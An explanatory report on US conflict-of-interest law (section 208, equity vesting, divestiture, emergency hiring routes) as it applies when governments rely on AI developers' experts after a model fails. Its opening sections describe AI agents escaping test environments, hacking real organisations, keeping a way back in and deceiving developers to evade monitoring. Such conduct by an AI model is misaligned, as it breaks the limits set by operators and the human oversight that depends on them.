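# Conflicts of interest when governments rely on AI developers' own experts in a crisis

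## Why governments call on an AI developer's own people when its model fails

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best known. When one of their models fails badly, for instance by breaking into another organisation's computers, a government may need people who understand the model to work out what happened and what to do about it. Most of those people work for the company that built it, used to work there, or work for a competitor. They may well give the best advice available, but their careers or a good deal of their money may also depend on what they find. Rules on such conflicts of interest are much older than AI, and governments have applied them in emergencies in other industries. They are especially hard to apply in an AI emergency because there are few experts to choose from and little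 time to choose.

### What counts as an incident

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or test AI agents. Agents are models joined to software that lets them use tools and act on their own. *Key Practices* defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's current term for AI in general.) An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes cases where a model obeys malicious text planted on a web page. An incident does not have to harm an outsider. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an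 incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Legislators have mostly defined incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the EU's AI Act reserves "serious incident" for harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, whose definition New York has adopted, also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that escapes its test environment and harms nobody would therefore be an incident under the American guidance but not a "serious incident" in the EU. The EU allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents.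 California generally allows fifteen days, but only 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. The fact that such a wide range was credible suggests that there was little monitoring.

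### What someone has to find out in the first days

Four things are urgent: what the model did, whether it is still doing it, why it did it, and what would stop it.

To find out what the model did, investigators have to reconstruct its actions from logs, which record the instructions it received, the commands it issued and the machines it contacted. The volume of data makes this difficult. Johnson reported on October 2026 testimony to Congress by Chris Painter, president of METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and investigates AI incidents. Painter said developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there was too much data for people to sift through. A government investigator would therefore need both the logs and tools for reading them, and the developer probably has the only tools made for this.

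It is hard to establish whether the activity is continuing, because an agent may have left itself a way back in or passed notes to other agents. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to map every such channel in advance, especially any that would let an agent copy the model or run it unobserved. If a developer has not done this, someone has to do it during the emergency, and only a person who knows the company's internal network can judge whether the map is complete.

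Finding the cause requires the oldest records. Sidhu and colleagues divide the necessary records into two kinds. Technical context covers how users interacted with the system, what the agents did, and any changes in their tasks or permissions. Organisational context covers design changes after release, the company's documented safeguards and assumptions about risk, and who could approve what. An engineer who reads only the technical records could miss that a manager had waived a safeguard a month earlier.

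Switching the model off is a crude way to stop the behaviour. If hospitals or banks depend on the model, officials will want a narrower fix, such as adding a filter, withdrawing one tool or returning to an earlier version. To choose, they need to know whether the earlier version has the same flaw, which again depends on how the company trained it.

### Why the answers sit with the developer

The model itself consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Developers guard them closely because they are valuable and because a thief could run the model without safeguards. Yet an investigator would not learn very much from the weights alone, because nobody can read the reason for an action directly off the numbers, and the methods for looking inside a model remain partial. Much of the explanation lies in the training records, which show what data went in, which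 behaviour earned a reward, and what changed between versions. Staff also know things they have never written down, such as which alarm goes off for no reason, or which odd habit turned up in an earlier training run and seemed to go away.

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the best-resourced official testing body for which figures are at hand, do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute, however, says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts may be true if the institute learns about methods in general but does not see the records of particular models. In either case, it depends on the companies' goodwill because it has no regulatory power.

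Outsiders can still learn a lot by testing models. According to the same newspaper account, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has examined, and it got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Such tests show that a model can misbehave, but they are much less useful for explaining why it did so in a particular incident, under instructions and permissions the testers never saw.

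A developer does not see everything either. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and firms that build on the model, and that none of these can see all the signs. They cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The victim of a break-in also has its own logs, which may contradict the developer's. Outsiders can therefore partly answer the first of the four questions, but they are much less able to answer the question of cause.

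The importance of tacit knowledge is the hardest part of this explanation to document, but one indirect sign of it is that governments recruit from the developers. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who led work there on making models behave as intended, became head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart. Such hiring shows only that skill in the field is concentrated in a few firms, not that outsiders with the right records would be unable to diagnose a firm's model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

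### How small the government side is

That American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" within the government.

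CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a higher estimate of about $15 million for 2026, because it includes a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. By that estimate, the British institute has almost six times as much. Both ratios are consistent with the institute's stated funding of £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the spring 2026 exchange rate.

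Staff numbers are less exact. The British institute claims more than 100 technical staff, while The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in total. Transformer put the institute's workforce at more than three times CAISI's, which would give CAISI around thirty people, or somewhat more if the British total includes policy and operations staff. These are small numbers even for routine testing. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, has said that it probably needs close to $100 million a year.

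Money does not fully solve the recruitment problem, either. The British institute pays staff below the senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies to work there. Some took the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests a limited stay.

CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned three months later, as the news site Axios reported in *Scoop*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in early November the centre still had no permanent leader.

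CAISSI's place in the government is also changing. In October, Reuters's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings might be softened to suit the tech industry, while others thought that being close to the president could bring prominence and funds. The Associated Press story also says that the centre has stopped publishing its research, but this is too sweeping, since NIST's news list includes the October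 guidance and an item on a Chinese model released in August. According to Transformer, the administration halted only the release of model assessments in June, and it allowed exceptions.

In an emergency, a team of this size would have to borrow surge experts, people whom a government brings in for a short time because its own staff cannot cope alone. CAISI had already invited outside specialists, in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (December 2025), to come as federal employees, as guest researchers or through collaborations with nonprofits. There are few such nonprofits. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, both for testing and for responding to incidents like the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The critics ask why the developers do not use established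 cybersecurity firms. Such firms know how to investigate a break-in, but may not know how a model's training led it to attempt one.

### What a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest or tie could bias an official judgement, whether or not it does. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic. His stake gave him a conflict of interest even though he had done nothing wrong, and he ended the conflict by selling the stake after he joined.

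Ethics rules commonly distinguish three forms of conflict of interest. In an actual conflict, an official's current duties involve her private interest. In a potential conflict, she has the interest but her duties do not yet involve it. For example, an adviser on school computing who owns shares in an AI company has a potential conflict, which becomes actual if her minister asks her to investigate that company. A perceived conflict exists when a reasonable outsider would suspect improper influence, even if there is none. Perception matters in a crisis because the public has to decide whether to believe an official who announces that a model is safe to switch back on.

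Bias, unlike a conflict of interest, is a slant in the judgement itself. It can occur without a conflict. For example, an academic with no financial stake who has argued for years that a company's methods are reckless may be inclined to find them reckless when assessing them. A person with a conflict may still judge fairly. Corruption is the deliberate abuse of a public role for private gain, such as taking a payment to leave a finding out of a report. Most people with conflicts never do anything like this, so rules aimed only at bribery would miss most of the problem.

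Regulatory capture is an institutional problem in which an agency comes, usually over years, to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. It can happen even if none of the agency's staff own shares in that industry. The worry about softened findings at CAISSI is partly about capture and partly about political pressure, and requiring employees to declare their investments would not settle it.

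### Four experts

Suppose a model made by company A has broken out of a test and into the systems of several other firms. A is the responsible developer, meaning the company whose model is involved in the incident. The government has four people it could call by the evening, all of them invented for this example.

Ana helped to train the model that failed. She is on secondment to the government from A, which still employs her and expects her back. A has also promised her $4 million of unvested shares, which become hers only if she stays with the company until certain dates.

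Ben left company A 14 months ago and has sold all his shares. As a former employee, he may still owe A a duty of confidence. He knows how the company works and whom to ask, but the failed model may not have existed when he left.

Chloe works for B, A's closest rival. She builds similar systems and would recognise many kinds of fault immediately. She has never seen A's internal records, and A would prefer to keep them from her. B stands to gain customers if A's model stays offline.

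Dev works for a nonprofit that tests models. He owns no shares in any AI company and has never worked for one. His organisation needs free access to A's models to do its work, and A could end that access.

Ana probably knows the most about the failed model and has the most money at stake. For the other three, the link between knowledge and independence is less simple. Ben has no shares, but he may have friends at A and a reputation that rests on what he built there. Dev's interest belongs to his employer and would not appear on a list of his personal investments. Chloe's tie might incline her to blame A, or to be cautious if B's own models could have the same flaw. A rule based only on shareholdings would exclude Ana and admit the other three, but if the government excluded everyone with a tie, it would be left with its own thirty or so people, an agent possibly still at large, and logs that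 they may not be able to read. The central question is whether a government can get help that is both expert and independent in time.

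## Shares, salaries and other financial interests

American conflict-of-interest law covers much more than shareholdings. Its central rule, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for federal officials to work on certain matters that affect their own finances. The rule applies throughout the executive branch, including to special government employees, who serve for no more than 130 days in a year. The crime is taking part in such a matter, so an official can commit it even if their advice is honest and correct.

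### The elements of the offence

An official commits the offence if, in her government role, she participates personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which she knows she has a financial interest. The regulation interpreting the statute, *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2009), adds that the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on that interest.

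Participating personally means participating directly, which includes actively supervising a subordinate. Participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if it does not decide the outcome. In one of the regulation's examples, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of shares in a company that her agency is investigating. She may still tell the investigators how many people they can hire, because staffing is peripheral to the case. Reading a failed model's logs and advising on the cause would be central to the matter. A brief contribution can count if it concerns a critical step, so it would probably be enough if Ana told officials in a single phone call that an earlier version of the model was safe.

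A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on a distinct and identifiable class of them. A rule for meat-packing companies alone qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer in the country does not. The regulation also gives an example closer to an AI emergency. How the United States should respond to the invasion of an ally is not a particular matter, because the response affects every part of society, but whether to close a specific pipeline in the war zone is. By analogy, Ana could help officials plan how the country should cope with AI failures in general, but she would have to leave the room when they discussed suspending A's model. A crisis meeting might switch between these two topics several times in an hour.

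The knowledge requirement protects people who do not know what they own, for instance because a trust holds their shares. It would not protect Ana, who knows what A has promised her.

An effect is direct if the government's action has a close causal link to the financial interest. It is predictable if the possibility of gain or loss is real rather than speculative. The amount of the gain or loss does not matter. For shareholders, the test covers effects on the company, not only on its share price, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), a set of guides for federal ethics officials. A $1 million penalty would affect Google's finances without visibly moving the share price of its parent, Alphabet. An official who owned Alphabet shares could not work on that penalty unless an exemption or waiver applied.

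### Whose interests count

The statute treats some other people's interests as the official's own. They are those of:

- her spouse and minor children;
- her general partner in a business;
- any organisation that she serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee;
- anyone with whom she is negotiating over a future job, or already has an arrangement for one.

Ana would therefore have a conflict even if she owned no shares, assuming that her secondment makes her a federal employee for this purpose. A still employs her, so A's financial interests count as hers. The same applies to Chloe if B lends her to the government. The Office of Government Ethics explains that the rule covers both companies and nonprofits, and both paid and unpaid positions.

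Dev's position is less clear. His nonprofit's interests count as his, but the statute applies only if the investigation would affect them directly and predictably. In a comparable example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a university researcher sits on a committee that reviews medical devices. He may not review a kidney device that a company is paying his university to help develop, because the university would have to do more testing in response to the committee's comments. He may still review the same company's heart device. Dev would probably be barred in the same way if A paid his nonprofit to test the failed model. If A only gave the nonprofit free access, A might end it out of annoyance, but that loss would depend on a further decision by A, and a lawyer could reasonably call it speculative. The statute may therefore not cover the pressure that matters most to Dev.

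Former employers are not on the list. Ben has no shares in A and no longer works there, so section 208 would not stop him from investigating it. A separate rule on impartiality generally requires an official to get clearance before handling a case that involves an employer she left within the past year, but Ben left 14 months ago. He would have a conflict under section 208 if he began negotiating with A about a job, but not if he only hoped for one privately.

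If an investigator's husband owns shares in A, the law treats them as hers. If he only draws a salary from A, section 208 keeps her off the case only if the case would affect his job, pay or benefits. Section 208 does not cover an unmarried partner's interests, however many shares he has, but the impartiality rules may still require her to ask for clearance.

Section 209 of the same title also forbids outside employers to pay federal officials for their government work, but it exempts special government employees and people who serve without pay. So A could lawfully keep paying Ana while she served as a special government employee, but her job at A would still disqualify her under section 208 from the investigation for which the government wanted her.

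### Small holdings

Some investments are too small or too diluted to matter, and the regulation exempts them. These are the limits that would apply to an investigation of A:

| Type of holding | What an investigator may keep |
|---|---|
| Listed shares in A, the party to the case | Up to $15,000 |
| Listed shares in other companies that the case affects | Up to $25,000, including any shares in A |
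| Funds that concentrate on one affected sector | Up to $50,000 across all such funds |
| Diversified funds | Any amount |
| Shares in a private company | None |
| Options and restricted stock units | None, even if the company is listed |

The limits on shares apply to the combined holdings of the official, her spouse and her minor children. If she and her husband each own $8,000 of shares in the company under investigation, they are $1,000 over the $15,000 limit. Holdings can also rise above the limit during the work. An official whose shares rise from below $15,000 to $17,500 has to stop working on the matter, sell the excess or obtain a waiver.

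The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the $5,000 limit to $15,000. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still used that figure in July 2026. The $25,000 and $50,000 limits in the table come from the 2009 edition.

The exemptions apply only to publicly traded securities, so they do not cover private companies. A share counts as publicly traded if the company has registered it with the Securities and Exchange Commission and it trades on an American exchange. A person with a single share in a private developer would need a waiver to investigate it, while a colleague with $15,000 of Alphabet shares could investigate Google without one. The reason may be practical, since an ethics official cannot look up the market value of a private share. But the exemptions are therefore least useful to people from young, private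 companies.

### How AI companies pay their staff

Developers pay many of their researchers partly in cash and partly in company shares or rights to shares. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the strike price. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once the employee meets certain conditions. Restricted stock consists of shares that the employee already owns but may have to give back if she leaves too soon.

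The employee earns these claims through vesting, typically in instalments over about four years. At private companies, RSUs often have a second condition, such as a sale of the company or a stock market flotation, so someone may work the full four years and still not own a share. But the Office of Government Ethics advises that options and RSUs can create a conflict of interest as soon as the employee receives them, even if they have not vested.

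All of these claims are hard to value in a week. A private company has no daily share price, and the price from its last funding round may be months old. That price also usually applies to preferred shares, which have rights that ordinary staff shares lack. After a serious incident, the old price is an even worse guide because nobody has yet traded on the news. Options are harder still to value because their worth also depends on the strike price and the time left to exercise them.

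Employees often cannot sell their holdings quickly. Unvested claims generally cannot be sold, and private companies usually restrict the sale of vested shares. Many employees have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors offer to buy staff shares at a set price. The company decides when this happens and may cap how much each person can sell. After a flotation, a lock-up normally prevents staff from selling, often for about six months. An employee with freely tradable shares might still be unable to sell them lawfully if she knew about an incident that the company had not announced. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of developers, notes that former employees of private companies also find it difficult to sell at short notice.

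### Ana's $4 million

Suppose A is private, its shares are worth $50 each, and Ana's $4 million consists of 80,000 unvested RSUs. If A's value falls by 10%, she loses $400,000 on paper. A fall of 0.4% would cost her $16,000, which is more than the $15,000 she could hold in a listed company and still investigate it.

The same fall could cost Ana much more if she held options. Suppose she instead had 400,000 options with a strike price of $40. At a share price of $50, each would be worth $10 if she could use it today, for a total of $4 million. If A's share price fell 10% to $45, each option would be worth $5, and her stake would halve to $2 million. (A trader would put the loss somewhat lower, because the price might recover before the options expire.) An ethics official who knew only that Ana had $4 million in equity could not tell which of these positions she was in.

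Keeping her job may matter more to her than the share price, because she loses all her unvested shares if A dismisses her. If her findings made dismissal ten percentage points more likely, her expected loss would be $400,000, the same as from a 10% fall in A's value. She could therefore have a strong reason to avoid embarrassing her managers even if she were sure the market would ignore her report.

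There are several ways in which she might try to end the conflict:

**Selling.** This would normally remove a conflict that arose from shares, but Ana cannot sell what has not vested.

The Office of Government Ethics accepts that unvested options and RSUs no longer create a conflict once an employee has forfeited them. Ana would be giving up $4 million for what might be a few weeks of government work. She would also have to resign, because A's interests would still count as hers as long as she remained on its staff. If A promised to rehire her afterwards, that would be an arrangement for future employment, which also creates a conflict.

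**Early vesting.** A could release Ana's shares immediately so that she could sell them. If it did so after she had joined the government, this might amount to an illegal supplement to her federal salary. If A made an exception for her because she was entering government, the release could also count as a special payment from a former employer, whenever it happened. If that payment exceeded $10,000, Ana would have to recuse herself from cases involving A for two years, so she could not investigate A even after selling her shares. This recusal is not required if A releases the shares under an existing policy that treats people leaving for government no better than anyone else. A developer that wanted its staff to be available in an emergency could adopt such a policy in advance.

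**Pledging the shares to charity.** A promise to give shares away later does not transfer them. If Ana pledged half her stake, a 10% fall would cost her $200,000 and the charity another $200,000, and she might care about both. Some developers match their employees' donations, which increases the amount that depends on the company's success. Completing the gift would end her own interest in the shares, but if she gave them to a foundation where she was a trustee, the foundation's interests would count as hers.

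In practice, Ana could join the investigation within a week only if she received a waiver or was willing to resign and give up the money. For the ordinary form of waiver, an official must find that Ana's interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. That finding would be hard to justify for an interest of $4 million.

### Tax relief for people who sell

Some experts have shares they can sell, but the tax on a large gain may be an obstacle. Congress has addressed this with the certificate of divestiture, which lets an official who has to sell an asset because of a conflict defer capital gains tax. She must put the proceeds into US government securities or diversified funds within 60 days.

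An engineer who used to work at A might have paid $100,000 for shares that are now worth $2 million. If she sells them to join the investigation, her gain is $1.9 million, and at a tax rate of 20% she owes $380,000. With a certificate, she could reinvest the whole $2 million and pay the tax later.

An expert who joins as a special government employee cannot get a certificate of divestiture. Section 1043 of the tax title in the U.S. Code (2015) and the regulation in the eCFR both exclude this group. One possible justification is that someone who serves for a short time can keep her shares and stay out of the few cases that affect them. This makes sense for a part-time member of an advisory committee, but much less sense for a surge expert hired to work on a single case, who has to sell her shares to be of any use. Regular employees, their spouses and their dependent children are eligible.

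An expert must also get the certificate before selling her shares. In one of the regulation's examples, a nominee for a Defense Department post sells her shares straight after her Senate hearing and loses the relief. An expert who sold on Monday so that she could start work on Tuesday would lose it too, unless she had already applied through her agency's ethics official and the Office of Government Ethics had approved the request.

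The relief covers only capital gains. If the tax authorities treat the profit on an employee's option shares as ordinary income, as in another of the regulation's examples, the employee cannot get a certificate. Many AI employees would face this problem with at least part of their holdings.

### Funds, suppliers and rivals

An investigator may hold any amount in a diversified fund, even if the fund owns shares in the company under investigation. The usual reasoning is that a single company makes up only a small part of such a fund, but that part can still be worth a lot. If an investigator has $1 million in an index fund that keeps 6% of its money in A's chip supplier, $60,000 of her savings is invested in that supplier. The exemption covers her, but a colleague who directly held $26,000 of the supplier's shares would be over the limit for companies that are not parties to the case.

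The colleague would have a conflict only if the case had a direct and predictable effect on the supplier. If A is one of a cloud provider's largest customers, an order to suspend A's model could reduce the provider's income almost immediately. A chip maker with a long queue of buyers might lose little, because it could sell the same chips to someone else. A cloud provider that also owns part of A could lose on its investment as well as its sales.

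Shares in a rival raise the same question, except that the owner gains if A does badly. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a committee member who reviews a new cancer drug while owning $20,000 of shares in the maker of the only competing drug. She may take part because her holding is below $25,000. She would have no exemption if the rival were a private company, as many AI developers have been. Someone who had sold A's shares short, betting that their price would fall, would also have no exemption.

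Under these rules, some financial ties to a company do not disqualify an official from work that involves it. In another of the regulation's examples, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency is due a pension of $500 a month from a large waste company where he used to work. Section 208 does not bar him from checking the company's compliance with waste rules, because his findings are unlikely to stop it paying his pension. An AI researcher with a fixed pension from Google could be in a similar position, but one with Google stock options would not be.

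### How many experts hold shares

Brundage and colleagues state that "many" experts on frontier AI own equity in the developers. Their contributors include staff from several organisations that test AI models, so they are well placed to know, but they give no figure from which a government could tell how many people it would lose by excluding shareholders. They worry that a complete ban could leave too few qualified auditors, so they suggest that the lead auditor should own no direct equity in the company, while other team members could own some if they disclosed it.

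This compromise would not satisfy section 208 if the team members were federal employees. A junior member who analyses the logs participates in the investigation just as the leader does, and disclosure alone would not make her participation lawful. She would need an exemption or a waiver.

The statute applies only to people who act for the government, so it does not prevent investigators from questioning people who have a conflict. If Ana stayed at A and answered the investigators' questions as A's employee, she would not be breaking section 208, whatever she owned. The government would get much of her knowledge this way, but it would need someone of its own who could tell whether her answers were complete.

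## Emergency hiring of industry experts under US law

A US agency that needs an outside expert within days has several legal ways to bring one in. They differ in who pays the expert and how long she may stay, but most importantly in whether section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest rule, applies. Section 208 covers federal officials, paid or unpaid, but normally not people who work under a contract. An engineer who owns shares in the responsible developer could therefore commit a crime by analysing its logs as a federal official, but could lawfully do the same work as a contractor.

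| Route | Who pays | Does section 208 apply? | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary expert or consultant | The agency; also her employer, if she is a special government employee | Yes | One year full-time, renewable once; 130 days in a year as a special government employee |
| Emergency volunteer | Nobody, or her employer | Yes, if she does an official's work | The length of the emergency |
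| Executive reserve | The agency, or nobody | In general, yes | The length of the call-up |
| Loan from a university or nonprofit | The lender, the agency or both | Yes | Two years, plus two |
| Loan from a company to the Pentagon | The company | Yes | One year, plus one |
| Tech Force | The agency, while company shares keep vesting | Yes | Two years |
| Army Reserve officer | The Army, and sometimes her employer | Yes, while on duty | No fixed limit for part-time service |
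| Contractor | The agency, under the contract | Normally no | Usually one year, if the agency skips competition |

### Short appointments and unpaid help

"Special government employee" is a category in ethics law, not a way of hiring someone. An agency appoints the expert under some other legal power, and she falls into the category if the agency expects her to work no more than 130 of the next 365 days.

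Agencies usually rely on section 3109 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which lets them hire experts and consultants without advertising the job if they have the necessary authority from Congress. Someone hired this way may lead the project she was hired for, but she may not supervise staff in general or make final policy decisions. Agencies also may not use section 3109 to cover a staff shortage. This restriction complicates hiring in an AI emergency, because an agency would have to argue that it lacked a particular skill rather than enough people. An agency that needs someone for only a few weeks can instead use a 30-day appointment for critical needs, which it may extend once for another 30 days.

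The 130-day limit allows 26 working weeks, which is enough for most emergencies, and part-time work can spread those days over a much longer period. The best-known test of the limit involved David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. That September, when 167 business days had passed since the inauguration, eight members of Congress sent him a letter asking how many days he had worked (Senator Warren's office, 2025). His investment firm had said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. Under the government's guidance, a day counts if the person is paid for it or does more than trivial work, so an adviser who answers emails from home can use up days without coming to the office.

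Section 1342 of Title 31 forbids federal agencies to accept voluntary services, except in emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property. The ban was originally adopted because people who had worked for nothing tended to ask Congress for payment later. In 1990 Congress narrowed the exception by excluding ordinary government work whose suspension would not imminently threaten life or property. If an AI agent were still breaking into hospital computers, an agency could almost certainly accept a volunteer's help to stop it. The agency would have a much weaker case for using volunteers to study the cause two weeks after the company had switched the agent off.

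An agency can usually avoid this question by appointing the expert formally and having her agree in writing, before she starts, to take no pay. Government lawyers have long treated service under such an agreement as different from the voluntary service that the law forbids. Section 208 still applies to her even if she is unpaid.

The executive reserve under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, comes closest to a plan for emergencies. Agencies may enrol people from industry in peacetime, train them and call them up when needed. Under a 2012 executive order, an agency head can activate a unit once the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined in writing that an emergency affects the national defence and that the agency needs the unit. If agencies enrolled AI engineers, they could settle questions about shares and confidentiality before a crisis. However, the reserve has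 been largely dormant for decades, and agencies can call up only people they have already enrolled. Much of the Act also lapses unless Congress renews it.

### Loans from universities, nonprofits and companies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outside institutions lend their staff to federal agencies, but for-profit companies are not eligible. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, the lender must be a state, local or tribal government, a university or college, a federally funded research centre, or one of a few other kinds of organisation, including nonprofits that advise or do research for governments as one of their main functions. So A could not lend Ana under this law, and B could not lend Chloe. Dev's nonprofit might be able to lend Dev if an agency certified the nonprofit and Dev had worked there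 for at least 90 days.

These loans can be quick to arrange. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, says in its guide *Intergovernment Personnel Act* that the two sides need only a written agreement, not its approval. They can share the cost however they like. The borrowed person may lead a project and assign work, but may not discipline staff or write their annual appraisals.

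America's AI testing centre has used this route since its early days. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked there full-time from April 2024 to January 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Reich (2025) recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that one of his chief qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything", because Stanford was paying him. Congress had given the institute no budget of its own at the time. Reich said that, as a political scientist, he found it strange that outside bodies could pay for people to become full-time federal staff.

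When an outside employer pays a lent expert, the employer's own funders can also be a source of conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Georgetown University lent Ben Buchanan, an AI policy researcher, to the Biden White House. Georgetown kept paying him, and the government reimbursed it monthly. His research centre at Georgetown had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. That foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz argued that fellows on such loans were shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

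The documents show the chain of funding, but they don't show that anyone used it to give Buchanan instructions. Under Section 208, Georgetown's financial interests would have counted as his while he remained its employee, but the interests of a donor to his research centre would not have. No one knows how common such arrangements are across the government. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that OPM lacked complete data on how often agencies used the programme.

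Congress has also let agencies borrow staff from companies. A programme created in 2002 covered information technology staff, but agencies could not start new loans under it after five years. The Pentagon has a similar pilot, whose terms appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* as printed in June 2025. The company may keep paying the person it lends, but conflict-of-interest laws apply to her as if she were a Pentagon employee. She can also qualify for tax relief when she sells shares, which special government employees cannot.

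The pilot is a poor fit for an AI emergency, however. A loan must last at least three months, no more than 50 people can take part at once, and the printed text allows no new loans after 31 December 2026. Borrowed staff are also barred from access to trade secrets or other non-public information that is commercially valuable to their own company. If B lent Chloe to the Pentagon, this rule would probably keep her from seeing A's training records, which would be very valuable to B. Either the Pentagon or the company can also end a loan at any time for any reason, so an employer could withdraw an investigator whose questions it disliked.

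### The ban on outside pay

Section 209 bans outside pay for government work, and both the payer and the official commit a crime if they break it. The exceptions, listed in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, cover most of the people in this section. Congress has exempted special government employees, unpaid officials, technology staff on the company loans just described, and reservists whose employers top up their pay during certain kinds of mobilisation. Officials may also stay in a former employer's pension or other benefit plan.

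That leaves people who take a paid government job for more than 130 days and still want to receive some compensation from their company. The US Tech Force, OPM's program to bring technologists into government, depends on them. It recruits managers from companies including OpenAI and xAI, who take unpaid leave for one or two years and expect to go back. Their restricted stock would normally continue to vest while they were away. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), called the uncertainty over section 209 an "existential challenge" for the program, since nearly everyone it wanted to recruit had deferred pay of this kind.

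In the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a legal opinion of 3 March, government lawyers concluded that such vesting is generally lawful. They reasoned that section 209 forbids pay only if there is an intentional, direct link between the money and the government work. They look for such a link by considering six factors:

- whether the company has substantial dealings with the agency;
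- whether the employee can influence the government on the company's behalf;
- whether the company has said that it means to pay for government service;
- whether the circumstances point to some other motive;
- whether people outside government get the same benefit;
- whether the company hands out the benefit on a basis unrelated to government service.

Shares that a company awarded in 2024 pass this test fairly easily if their vesting schedule depends only on continued employment. A discretionary award made just before or after the company nominated the employee might not pass.

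The opinion has limits that matter for AI developers. The lawyers assumed a large, listed company with many kinds of customers, and a fairly junior employee working on technical projects. They expressly excluded start-ups and the more complicated pay packages of top executives. They also accepted OPM's assumption that Tech Force members would stay out of any matter affecting their own company. An OpenAI manager on the Tech Force could keep her shares partly because she would not be investigating OpenAI.

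Richard Painter, who was an ethics lawyer in the George W. Bush White House, doubts that this separation will hold even in ordinary work. He told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that it would have been "a no-go" in his time for someone to advise the government on AI while owning AI stock. His objection has some force because one of the Tech Force's tasks is to bring AI into federal agencies, and decisions about that could affect several developers at once. The scheme is also slow. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, OPM planned an initial wave of fellows by spring 2026 and the first regular cohort by that September. If a model failed, the scheme could supply people already in government, but it could not bring in new ones within days.

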